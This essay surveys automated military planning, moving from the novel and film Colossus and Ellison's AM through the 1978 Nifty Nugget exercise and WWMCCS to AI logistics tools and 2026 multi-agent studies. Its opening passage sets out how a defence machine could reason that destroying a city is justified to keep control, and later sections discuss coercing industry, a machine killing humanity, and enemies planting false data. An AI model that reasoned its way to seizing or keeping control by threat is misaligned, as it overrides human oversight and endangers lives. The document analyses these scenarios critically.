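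A machine built for defence could reach this point without seeking power for its own sake. Suppose it considers only expected deaths, and estimates that human control carries a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that would kill 500 million people, or 5 million expected deaths a year. It would then judge destroying a city of one million to be justified if that kept it in control. The same rule could justify taking over any factory that might supply a war.

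### From missiles to cement

Missiles are a clumsy way to manage industry. Colossus can't use one on a lazy foreman without losing the cement works, but it can threaten to destroy a city unless the government finds 10 per cent more cement. The government already has ministries, inspectors and police who can make the cement works obey, so Colossus needs to frighten only a few people at the top. It could plausibly use its weapons to control industry this way, and quickly, as long as the government still functions and its subordinates still obey it. Each city that Colossus destroys makes both less likely and kills workers it could have used.

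Colossus also has to know whether people have obeyed. People at a cement works who fear for the nearest city have a strong reason to report 110 tonnes when they have made 100. Colossus would then have Henderson's problem, but unlike Henderson it would not know who was lying.

In the film, technicians try this kind of resistance on the missiles themselves by secretly disabling the warheads during routine servicing. It is a good plan, because any weapon that needs human maintenance gives the workers who service it a way to refuse. It fails because Colossus has been watching, and Colossus explodes two missiles in their silos as punishment. But a few hundred missiles are much easier to watch than an economy. To detect every false report about valves, flour and spare tyres, Colossus would need a huge number of inspectors and would have to check on them too.

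Colossus can therefore probably use its control of the missiles to obtain a few large, visible things, such as an empty island or a new computer. But that control is a poor way to run thousands of factories from day to day, because Colossus would need people to cooperate willingly.

The novel and the film end differently on this point. Colossus tells Forbin that in time people will respect and even love it. The film ends with his answer, "Never!", while the novel ends with "Never?", according to *Colossus (novel)*. Jones later wrote two sequels, and at the end of the second, Colossus is to remain humanity's guardian until people learn to guard themselves, according to EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*. The film's last line is stronger, but the novel's is more troubling because people who had come to love Colossus would have no reason to lie to it about cement.

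### AM and the war that was too complex

In Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", first printed in the magazine IF (1967), a computer called AM has killed everyone on Earth except five prisoners, whom it has tortured underground for 109 years. One of them, Gorrister, keeps retelling the history to calm another, Benny.

In his account the Cold War turned into a third world war, which became so complex that people needed computers to handle it. China, Russia and the United States each dug shafts and built an AM, which first stood for Allied Mastercomputer and later for Adaptive Manipulator. Everything was fine until the builders had added so many elements that they honeycombed the whole planet. Then AM woke up, linked itself together and killed nearly everybody.

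The motive for building the computer is the most convincing part of Ellison's story. Planning gets harder faster than armies grow, because units compete for the same resources. A hundred units make 4,950 pairs that might need the same road or the same fuel, and a thousand make 499,500. If one power's computer could resolve these conflicts overnight and its rivals' staffs took a week, the rivals would have to build computers too, and none of them could safely stop. Jones's President gives up command in a single decision, but Ellison's governments may never have decided to, since each addition would have looked like a small improvement to a system they already relied on.

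Ellison explains little else about the mechanism. He doesn't say whether the machines aimed weapons, planned supplies or did both. He also doesn't explain how the enemy computers came to be connected, a step Jones works out carefully. Countries at war would be unlikely to run a cable between their command centres. Perhaps the shafts met underground, or the machines used radio, but Gorrister says only that AM "linked himself".

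He is just as vague about the massacre, in which AM "began feeding all the killing data, until everyone was dead". AM might have fed the data to automatic weapons, in which case people had given up command before the machine woke, and its waking only changed the targets. Or it might have fed the data to soldiers, who fired because the targets came from the usual source. The soldiers could have refused, at least until they were nearly all dead. Their mistake would have been closer to that of the officials in "The Defenders", who believe whatever their robots report.

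In the story, AM kills out of hatred. Ted, the narrator, says that AM entered his mind and made him understand this hatred. In the magazine version he explains, "We had allowed him to think, but to do nothing with it." In the later book text, quoted in LitCharts' *Humanity vs. Technology*, people created AM to think, and it had no use for its creativity. Only the magazine wording suggests that people held AM back. Neither explanation fits a machine that can make storms and giant birds and keep its prisoners from ageing. Ted also mentions the "innate loathing" that machines feel for their makers, but this only restates the hatred. According to Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, many neuroscientists think that what makes consciousness possible may not be unique to biological tissue. That makes AM's waking easier to accept, but a machine could become conscious without hating anyone.

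Hatred isn't needed to explain the massacre. The Chinese, Russian and American AMs presumably each held a list of targets in the other two countries. A machine that combined the three lists and carried on with the war would have had targets in all three countries and no side of its own to protect. Ellison doesn't say this, but it fits the phrase "all the killing data" well. This reading can't explain why AM spared five people in order to torture them, and Ted admits that none of them knows why it chose those five.

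Ellison also doesn't explain who keeps AM running. The prisoners pass a valley of rusting computer banks that AM has discarded, so it evidently replaces its own parts. It has needed copper, power and factories to do this for more than a century, but no factories appear in the story. AM is less believable than Colossus because it can kill its workforce and keep running, whereas Colossus has to threaten people to get a new computer built.

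Some of these gaps may be deliberate. Gorrister has told the history about a thousand times and tries to shorten it each time. Ted insists that he is the only sane prisoner while describing how the other four plot against him, and nobody is left who could correct him or Gorrister.

LitCharts concludes that humanity is responsible for its own undoing. At the end, Ted similarly suggests that people made AM because they unconsciously knew it could do better than they had. Like Wolfe's theory in *Limbo*, this explanation makes Gorrister, a conscientious objector who marched for peace, as responsible as the governments that built the machines.

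By then the prisoners can refuse AM only by dying. Ted and Ellen kill the other three with spears of ice, and Ted kills Ellen before AM can stop him. AM can't revive the dead, so it turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that can't kill itself.

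## Nifty Nugget, the 1978 exercise in which mobilisation broke down

In Harlan Ellison's story, governments build AM because a world war has become too complex for people to handle. The Pentagon had a real system for that problem, the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, or WWMCCS (pronounced "wimex"). It connected warning sensors, command posts, computers and communication lines so that the president and the military chiefs could follow events and send orders around the world. In October 1978 the Pentagon lost an imaginary war in Europe during Nifty Nugget, an exercise in which it used WWMCCS to mobilise.

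### Orders prepared in advance

A tank battalion going overseas needs railway wagons to reach a port, a ship at the port, and fuel and ammunition where it lands. Planners used WWMCCS computers to work out such movements before a crisis and store the results. Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, explains that once leaders made a decision, the computers automatically sent a series of orders to combat, transport and support units at the same time. Working out movements in advance saves time as long as the war follows the plan.

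The exercise began on 10 October with a simulated attack on Western Europe by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. More than a thousand players from 24 military organisations and 30 civilian agencies took part, working with paper and computers without moving real troops. According to Air Force Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983), they had to reinforce American units in Europe with some 400,000 soldiers and 350,000 tons of ammunition.

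When the main exercise ended after 21 days, the troops' supplies were still crossing the Atlantic or waiting in American ports. Air Force Magazine's *The Power Projection Shortfall* (1988) has all 400,000 soldiers dying in the first few weeks. In Pearson's more careful version, many of the troops never reached the front, and most of those who did were killed because the guns had no shells and the tanks had no fuel.

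### Too few aircraft and too many plans

Much of the failure came from shortages that better software could not have fixed, although it might have helped the Air Force use its aircraft more efficiently. The Air Force had 77 C-5s, the only aircraft large enough for the biggest equipment, and would have needed perhaps ten times as many. It was also short of spare engines and loading equipment. Hospitals in Europe could not treat all the wounded, so aircraft flew many of them to the United States, and for every three of those flights another aircraft had to carry medical kits back. Factories probably could not have supplied more equipment in the first months.

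The plans were faulty too. Planners had written a separate plan for each region, and together the plans called for many more aircraft than existed. Suppose the country has 250 transport aircraft, the plan for Europe uses 200 and the plan for the Middle East uses 150. A planner who checks each plan separately finds nothing wrong, but if both wars start in the same week, they need 350 aircraft.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare depended on one official to handle civilian evacuees, and that official retired just before the exercise. Nobody had taken over the job, and almost a million simulated evacuees arrived at military bases that were trying to send troops the other way.

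Divided authority caused a third group of faults. The Air Force ran the Pentagon's air transport agency, the Navy its sea agency and the Army its land agency. The air agency received 27 approved requests to move the same unit, each to a different place. The players could not agree on what "mobilisation" meant. A Pentagon review in 1980 found that no single document listed the emergency powers available to the president, twenty years after Plan D-Minus had tried to put such powers into envelopes.

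These findings warrant some caution because the evaluators looked for events that would confirm weaknesses they already suspected. The Logistics Management Institute's *Evaluation Plan Exercise Nifty Nugget 78* (1978) lists these weaknesses, including unclear authority, poor information and too little transport. The evaluators also doubted that the exercise would realistically test how the transport organisations worked together. Looking for failures may have led them to overlook what went well, but it does not easily explain the 27 requests for one unit.

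### Slow computers and old data

The computers performed badly. *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, says that participants from the Army's Forces Command thought the response time bordered on unsatisfactory. The machines had too little memory for all their users and could not keep up with the exercise and daily maintenance together. Much of the information also reached the computers through ordinary message traffic, so it was on average 8 to 12 hours old.

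The stored plans made the breakdown worse. When commanders unexpectedly decided to send a Marine unit to Iceland, they lost six days of airlift because staff had to take the old plans out of the computer and recalculate them by hand. Commanders make such decisions in any war, so the fault was in the system's design, which automated the sending of orders without making them easy to change.

None of these reports describes a general crash during Nifty Nugget. The more dramatic failures of WWMCCS happened on other occasions.

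| Occasion | Computer trouble |
|---|---|
| Prime Target exercise, March 1977 | 477 abnormal terminations in 772 attempts to use the network |
| Nifty Nugget, October 1978 | Slow responses, and data 8 to 12 hours old |
| Guyana crisis, November 1978 | The chiefs' crisis team out of contact for more than an hour |
| Proud Spirit exercise, November 1980 | Twelve hours to retrieve stored queries |

The twelve hours in the last row come from Proud Spirit and are easy to confuse with the age of the data in Nifty Nugget. During Proud Spirit, commanders asked so many questions that a computer set them aside to answer later, and technicians took half a day to retrieve them. A participant's remark that WWMCCS "just fell flat on its ass" is also about Proud Spirit.

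The 1977 figures count attempts to use the network, so they do not support Pearson's conclusion that it worked only about 38 per cent of the time. Users got through on 707 of the 772 attempts, and the Defense Department pointed out that a session could last for hours before it broke off. GAO replied that counting only the successful connections made the record worse, since 477 of those 707 sessions, or 67 per cent, ended in a fault.

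### What the auditors found

By 1979 the Pentagon had spent about $1 billion on computing for WWMCCS. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1979) concluded that the programme had still not met its objectives. The system was unreliable and transferred data inefficiently, and no person or organisation was responsible for its whole budget and management. The Defense Department had recognised the same problems in 1966 and started the programme to solve them.

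GAO put much of the blame on the choice of machine. In the early 1970s the Pentagon had bought 35 Honeywell computer systems designed for batch processing, in which a computer works through whole jobs in sequence. To answer a question, the machine had to load an entire program into memory, usually 25,000 to 40,000 characters. Other computers could divide a program into pages of 3,000 or 4,000 characters and load only the pages they needed. A memory of 200,000 characters can hold between five and eight whole programs, or at least fifty pages, so the second design can serve many more people in a crisis, when everybody asks questions at once.

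The commands had turned to local programs to get round the problem. At Forces Command, one such program took a few seconds to do a search that took the standard software up to 20 minutes. WWMCCS had 17 standard programs and about 470 local ones. Each American service paid for its own systems and had little incentive to make them work with anyone else's. The Soviet ministries had built hundreds of incompatible systems in the same decade for a similar reason.

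The Defense Department rejected the 1979 report as misleading. It argued that commands with different missions needed different programs and that military users considered the network a major success. Two months later it sent Congress the results of 272 interviews with users, who did not think the system was adequate in a crisis.

However, those interviews also suggest that GAO focused too narrowly on the machines. The Defense Department concluded from them that late, inaccurate and incomplete reports from the forces were a far more fundamental problem than the hardware. An Air Force audit in January 1978 supports this, finding that 47 per cent of the units had misreported their combat readiness and that reports overstated the available personnel by as much as 24 per cent. Isaac Asimov's fictional programmer Henderson had the same problem with his production data.

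The local programs help to explain the bad data. Commands ran the standard software mostly because they were ordered to use it for reports to headquarters, and they used their own programs for their own work. A clerk who enters figures that only a distant office will read has little reason to correct them. Forcing every command to use one standard program would have made the files tidier but probably no more accurate, unless the program was also useful to the people filling them in.

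### When one site goes down

Three weeks after Nifty Nugget, WWMCCS was used in a real crisis. Followers of the preacher Jim Jones killed an American congressman in Guyana, and more than 900 people then died at Jones's settlement. The joint chiefs' crisis team in Washington was holding a computer conference with a command in Florida when a thunderstorm cut the power there. The power soon returned, but the team could not rejoin because the Florida computer still listed it as signed on, and the software did not allow anyone to sign on twice. Technicians eventually got the team back in under a new name.

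The Pentagon calculated that the network had been available 95.5 per cent of the time during the crisis. GAO answered that availability is not reliability. A system can have nearly every part in working order and still fail at the task somebody needs it for. The auditors illustrated this with a chain in which every part must work. If a site has seven components and each is 99 per cent reliable, the site as a whole is about 93 per cent reliable:

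0.99<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.93

A task that needs six such sites depends on 42 components:

0.99<sup>42</sup> ≈ 0.66

GAO warned that these were not measurements of the real network. The example also assumes that the task needs all six sites. A message between two sites depends on only 14 components, so its reliability is about 87 per cent. A centralised plan that cannot go ahead until every site has reported is therefore much more fragile than one that lets any two sites make arrangements between themselves.

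WWMCCS had many computers, so unlike EMSIAC in *Limbo* it was not a single point of failure. But users could reach the network only through the computer at their own site, and if that failed they were cut off. Other sites had little spare capacity for them to use. When a presidential review team asked military commands about backups in 1978, a common response was "a shrug and a comment that manual procedures will have to do". In the Guyana crisis, an officer who couldn't get through by computer telephoned instead, which works for a small operation but not for moving 400,000 soldiers.

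A nuclear attack would have tested the network much harder than a thunderstorm. Stanford Research Institute's *Assessment of WWMCCS Performance in a Post-Nuclear Attack Environment* (1975) describes how to estimate what would still work. The analysts traced the communication routes from the national leadership to each regional commander, and from the commanders to their forces. They then estimated the damage to the stations along each route, scored the surviving routes, and mapped the areas of intense fallout.

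Each route's score was its share of the essential messages. Seven routes to the commander in Europe carried 28 such messages between them, so a route carrying 7 scored 25 per cent. If three routes carrying 7, 5 and 4 messages passed through the same switching centre, one bomb there would remove 16 of the 28, or 57 per cent of the capability, even though four of the seven routes survived.

This method is good at exposing shared weak points, but the total can mislead. The analysts counted only nine essential functions, such as assessing an attack or replanning strikes, so several routes must have carried messages for the same function. Losing 57 per cent of the messages might leave all nine functions working or cut the only route for one of them. The list has no separate function for transport or supply. The closest are monitoring forces and resources, and a general heading for civil responsibilities.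 A network could therefore score well and still be of little use for sending food to a bombed city.

### A commander for transport

The Pentagon created the Joint Deployment Agency in 1979 as the first remedy for the failures in Nifty Nugget. The agency built a computer system to match the Army's movements to ports and airfields with the departures of ships and aircraft. Although the agency could combine the three transport agencies' schedules, it could not order changes to them. In the 1980 exercise Proud Spirit, aircraft and their loads still failed to arrive together.

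The services resisted stronger central control. In February 1979 Admiral Samuel Gravely, who ran the Defense Communications Agency, proposed that his agency take over much of WWMCCS. The services saw this as an attempt to gain power at their expense, and their replies were so hostile that Gravely wondered whether they and he were trying to do the same thing. Centralising transport also met opposition. In 1982 Congress barred the Pentagon from merging the Army's and the Navy's transport agencies, and it didn't lift the ban until 1986.

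The Pentagon activated US Transportation Command in October 1987, putting the main parts of all three agencies under one officer, General Duane Cassidy, who also continued to run the Air Force's transport aircraft. A year later the command was due to take operational control of assets including 319 large transport aircraft and 52 Navy ships, while the services kept what they needed for their own special missions.

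The 27 requests are the best argument for this change. Somebody has to reject 26 of them, and under the old arrangement nobody clearly had the authority. The people directing the war must still decide whether the unit belongs in Germany or Iceland, but a transport commander can refuse to reserve 27 sets of aircraft until they do. The War Production Board had settled competing claims for steel in much the same way.

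The new command did not have enough transport to allocate, and Cassidy told the Senate that the country was short of both airlift and sealift. In 1988 the Air Force could provide about 45 million ton-miles of airlift a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), but it needed 66 million. Since 1980 the American merchant fleet had shrunk from 843 active ships to 369.

Centralisation also lets one office's mistakes do more damage. If the Navy's transport agency misjudged a priority in 1978, some ships sailed with the wrong cargo, but the same mistake by Transportation Command may put the wrong cargo on ships, aircraft and trains together. This is a reason to let other commanders see and challenge the schedule, but a weak argument for going back to three agencies, whose separate schedules had produced mismatches without anyone misjudging anything.

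The computers improved more slowly than the organisation. In 1983 an official told Air Force Magazine that the problems of coordinating airlift and sealift "are behind us now". That was premature. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control Information System* had already reported that the Pentagon expected to need ten more years to modernise WWMCCS. In 1988 Cassidy's most pressing communications and computing concern was still the lack of a network for planning and carrying out movements worldwide. Air Force Magazine reported that the existing network worked well for deliberate operations but was limited when a deployment moved fast.

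### Desert Shield and DART

In August 1990, Iraq invaded Kuwait and the United States began rushing forces to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. The plan for defending the region was still a draft, and planners had to finish the schedule of which units would move, when and how, while units were already leaving. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the region, wanted combat troops to arrive before many of their support units, and each such change disrupted the schedule further. One of the Navy's eight fast cargo ships also broke down in the Atlantic with part of an army division's equipment on board.

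Even so, more than 400,000 American troops were in the region when the air war began in mid-January 1991, about as many as the players of Nifty Nugget had tried to send to Europe. The planners of 1990 had an easier task, however, because they had five months and an enemy that did not attack the ports. In February 1992 the Secretary of Defense extended Transportation Command's wartime authority to peacetime, so that it would no longer have to change how it worked when a crisis began.

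The crisis also produced a new planning program, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A planner could edit the movement schedule on a screen and have the program estimate whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. If not, the planner changed the schedule and tried again. Marshall Wood had designed PARM around the same division of work between people and the machine. DART would have greatly helped the staff who recalculated the Iceland move by hand.

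Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and produced in hours a plan that would have taken weeks by older methods. It also reports DARPA's statement that this one application more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI.

The claim about speed is believable, but it concerns planning, and faster planning does not shorten a three-week voyage to Saudi Arabia. Russell and Norvig date DART's use to 1991, too late to help with the confusion of August 1990. It can have helped only with later movements, so it does not explain how the first troops got there.

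The claim about repayment is much weaker. It comes from the agency that had spent the money and needed to justify spending more. Checking it would require knowing what the later movements would have cost without DART, and the military did not repeat the deployment without it. Part of any saving may also have come from putting the schedule on a screen where planners could edit it, which owes little to thirty years of AI research. A better test would give two teams the same deployment, one with the new program and one with the old, and compare when the cargo arrived. The same test could be used on the AI tools that Transportation Command uses today.

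## AI in American military logistics in 2025 and 2026

Transportation Command, which the Pentagon set up after the failures of Nifty Nugget, tried out its newest AI tools during a war rather than in a controlled comparison. On 28 February 2026 the United States attacked Iran in coordination with Israel, and Iran responded by holding up ships near the Strait of Hormuz and striking American bases with drones and missiles. The command had to reroute aircraft through other ports and airfields and spread out its fuel stores. General Randall Reed, who leads the command, says in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) that "smart" systems helped it develop options and make decisions faster.

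### Thirty-three applications in two weeks

When the war began, the command's leaders moved data scientists and engineers from a separate building onto the floor of the operations centre. Staff brought them problems, and the team had 24 hours to produce a first working version of a tool. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said the team built roughly 33 applications in the first two weeks, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*.

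They built everything in the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, ship trackers and intelligence reports on one screen. Maven is best known for targeting, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits it with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The command uses the same platform to track aircraft and cargo.

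One of the new tools read the many incoming State Department cables and summarised those reporting anything likely to affect transport, such as a country's refusal to let military aircraft fly over it. Another gave Reed a summary, in about 15 seconds, of what had moved in a day and how much of it was late. Four or five people used to spend hours preparing that summary.

The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* also reports that other tools used data on munitions fired to anticipate demand, and filled gaps in data on fuel and maintenance. About half of the 33 apps were still in use in the autumn, and many details are classified. The article notes that the figures all come from one official and have not been independently confirmed. They also measure only speed, and a 15-second summary that misses a closed airfield may be worse than one that takes all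 morning.

All of these tools calculate. Reed can ignore a summary, but he cannot respond to a cable that the tool left out, because he won't know it exists. The officials in "The Defenders" had the same problem on a larger scale, because everything they knew about the war came from their robots. Keeping the original cables helps only if someone reads a sample of them.

The command came closer to taking advice from AI when it used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the operation. AI agents are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. The agents were advising if they ranked the airfields, but still calculating if they only listed runway lengths and fuel stocks.

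### Bots that buy things

The Defense Logistics Agency supplies the armed services with food, medicine, clothing, spare parts and much else. In September 2026 it had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously, according to *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026).

This probably makes the bots seem more intelligent than they are. The Defense Logistics Agency itself counts "nearly 200 automations", but calls them robotic process automation, which usually means software that repeats the fixed steps a clerk would take on a screen. The two counts may well refer to the same bots. The agency estimates that its automations save 300,000 working hours a year, or about 1,500 hours per bot, which is less than one full-time job.

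*Bot boost*, an agency article reposted by EIN Presswire, describes one team's bots, which route referrals, notify suppliers, retrieve proof of delivery and clean up records after the agency has awarded a contract. Across 20 uses, the bots completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours, or roughly 14 minutes a record. This is useful clerical work, and mistakes in it would usually be small.

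The Defense Logistics Agency's purchasing software handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Adarryl Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, in Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). Suppliers act on these orders. A firm can normally turn down a contract, but it generally has to accept an order that carries a priority rating under the Defense Production Act.

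Roberts wants fewer of these orders to drop out of the automatic process for a person to fix. That would save time, but these are the unusual orders, where a person is most likely to find a mistake. If 2 per cent of the 10,000 daily orders failed a check, staff would look at 200 a day. If one of those was for 1,000 engines and the previous order was for 10, a clerk could telephone the unit and ask about it. A program that corrected the order automatically would have no sure way to tell a typing error from a real request made because a war had started.

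### What the Marines are testing

The Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" at the theatre level, which covers a whole region such as the Pacific (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*). The name suggests an advisory tool that recommends what to send where.

A Marine major is developing the Logistics Capacity Estimator for one logistics group. According to DVIDS's *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG*, the estimator uses live data from units to calculate whether commanders can support an operation from their own resources, and if not, shows them why. The explanation is valuable because a commander who sees that the obstacle is a shortage of drivers can dispute the number of drivers.

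| System | What it does without a person | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Command's summary tools | Read cables and movement records and report on them | Calculate |
| Its munitions and fuel tools | Estimate demand and fill gaps in the data | Calculate |
| Its airfield agents | Assess airfields | Calculate, perhaps advise |
| Marine Logistics Capacity Estimator | Shows whether a unit can support an operation | Calculate |
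| Marine logistics decision engine (on test) | Presumably recommends how to supply a region | Probably advise |
| Defense Logistics Agency's bots | Route paperwork and notify suppliers | Clerical work, with some minor orders |
| Its automated contracts | Place about 10,000 orders a day | Order |

The software that gives orders is probably the simplest in the table, and the most advanced AI mostly gives people information. This is sensible because staff can thoroughly test a fixed purchasing rule and predict what it will do. The arrangement may not last if the agency gives its "digital employees" the harder purchases that people now handle.

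### One source of data

All these tools depend on data about what the military owns and where it is. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how AI might help resupply Army artillery with ammunition. It concluded that the main obstacle was getting access to the data, not writing the software, because much of the information exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

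Several parts of the Pentagon are therefore trying to establish a single official set of data. Roberts told a conference in October 2026 that his agency wants "a single authoritative source of data" in place of various systems, MeriTalk reports. The agency's guidance for the 2027 financial year calls for a unified "digital backbone" (Jamison, 2026, *DLA Releases FY 2027 Guidance Focused on Digital Backbone, Supply Chain Modernization*). The Army already treats a platform called Weapon System 360 as its authoritative system for predicting which units will be ready to fight, according to DVIDS's *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield*.

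In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office authority to make data available across the department. No Soviet institution had similar power over the ministries.

When everyone relies on one source of data, an error in it also reaches everyone. Suppose a depot holds 400 shells and a clerk enters 4,000. If the artillery unit keeps its own record, somebody may notice the discrepancy. If everyone uses the depot's entry, the transport planners, the purchasing software and the commander will all be working from a figure that includes 3,600 shells that don't exist, with no conflicting record to reveal the error. Keeping the original reports behind the official figure lets people see when they disagree.

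Roberts has argued against waiting for clean figures. "We are already making decisions based on imperfect data," the Defense Logistics Agency quotes him as saying in February 2026. This is fair, since some weapon parts take two to five years to buy and produce and the agency has to forecast from the data it has. But an officer can usually see when a spreadsheet is messy, and the same figures look much more reliable once a program has turned them into a tidy forecast.

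Combining data can also create secrets. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom imagines an AI system that can read maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment plans. If someone asked which units will probably be in trouble over the next 60 days, the system could produce a list that no single document contained. Lee's company sells security software, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger, but an enemy would want that list more than any of the records behind it.

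### One supplier

Maven connects each item of data to a real thing, such as a ship or a depot, through a layer that Palantir calls its Ontology. Samuelson told Vincent that there was "not much else, at least right now, on the market" that could do the job. He may be right, but each application his team builds on this layer makes Palantir harder to replace, because another supplier would have to rebuild both the connections and the applications.

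This is more serious because Maven is so widely used. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* finds that Palantir's share of defence revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors. Reed, speaking about ports and shipping routes, says that his command never plans around "a single point of success", but the command doesn't seem to apply that rule to its software.

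Maven's users could ask questions in ordinary English because the platform included Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that this arrangement was ending by April 2026 because Anthropic demanded that the military not use Claude for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens. The Pentagon said that Google, OpenAI and xAI were possible replacements. Google had left Project Maven years earlier, after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest.

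A supplier that can set conditions can refuse in a way that no official in the chain of command can. Whether this is a safeguard or a weakness depends partly on what the supplier refuses and when. A public dispute over targeting rules gives elected politicians a chance to take a position, but a supplier that switched off a transport system during a war would strand soldiers who had no part in the dispute. The Pentagon could reduce that risk without preventing public disputes by keeping its data in a format other software can read and by sometimes having staff run a day's movements without Maven.

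### False data and random routes

At a conference in September 2026, Reed warned that enemies may use AI to manipulate algorithms and lead military planners into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (DefenseScoop, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026). He also criticised his own side's use of supply systems that deliver just enough at just the right time. These systems assume perfect knowledge and a trusted environment, which he called a "self-induced vulnerability".

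As a partial answer, he proposes using AI to randomise routes and to send supplies forward before units ask for them. An enemy cannot predict random routes, which is also the advantage of the coin that Swift tosses in Asimov's story.

They do not protect a convoy from an enemy who can falsify the data behind the plan. Suppose convoys can take a fast road or a slow one. The enemy sets an ambush on the fast road and plants a false report that a bridge on the slow road has collapsed. A program that accepts the report will send every convoy down the fast road. Both the program and the staff who carried out its plan would be working correctly. Reed's command is building a secure data layer against this kind of attack, which makes the layer the obvious target. A driver who reports that the bridge is standing would defeat the deception, if someone at headquarters is willing to believe the driver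 over the official record.

### Teams in which nobody checks

If the military gives more logistics work to AI agents, it will have to choose between one agent that oversees the whole system and many that each manage a part. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to that decision.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

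Both goals cannot be met. The test set has 100 patients, of whom 28 have sepsis. Catching 95 per cent means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445:

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = 1,445

The budget pays for only 14 treatments, half the number of sick patients. The experiment therefore measured which goal the models gave up.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not communicate with each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading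 misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team.

The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points, which shrank to 4 when the researchers controlled for testing, finding and fixing. The explanation worked much less well for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

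Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, then make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any agent's code. The Nifty Nugget exercise, which produced 27 requests to move one unit, had needed a similar remedy.

Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable when patients may die. But the instructions also set a budget, and the team's cheaper programs came closer to it. An army may sometimes want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, since an agent in charge of tyres could do a lot of damage by trying to fix the ammunition plan.

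### One coordinator or many agents

The agents in that study all shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents different people to serve and too little of a resource to meet everyone's needs, which is closer to the disputes over steel in 1942. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, and compared one coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent.

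In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget. In a typical scenario, requests total 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and the budget is 100 million. The coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. Larger teams were also more passive. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82 per cent of the agents in teams of four acted at least once during the night, compared with 25 per cent in teams of sixteen.

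Separate agents also did worse in the other three settings, although the gap varied. In one setting, agents shared a group food order or a lodging booking, and one person had a special request. The team nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived. When the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in a rerun without the rule.

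Two remedies weaken the case that these results seem to make for a single controller. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent to the computing teams and told it to rank the jobs by value. With 4 or 8 users, these teams did better than the coordinator, even when every agent was free to ignore the lead's advice, but with 16 users they did not overtake it. In a clinic with a full calendar, separate agents with better booking instructions got 95 per cent of urgent patients seen in time and the displaced patients rebooked, against 84 per cent for the coordinator. So the teams had mainly lacked shared priorities and clear procedures, and a team can have both without giving one agent all the power. The Controlled Materials Plan had divided the work in much the same way.

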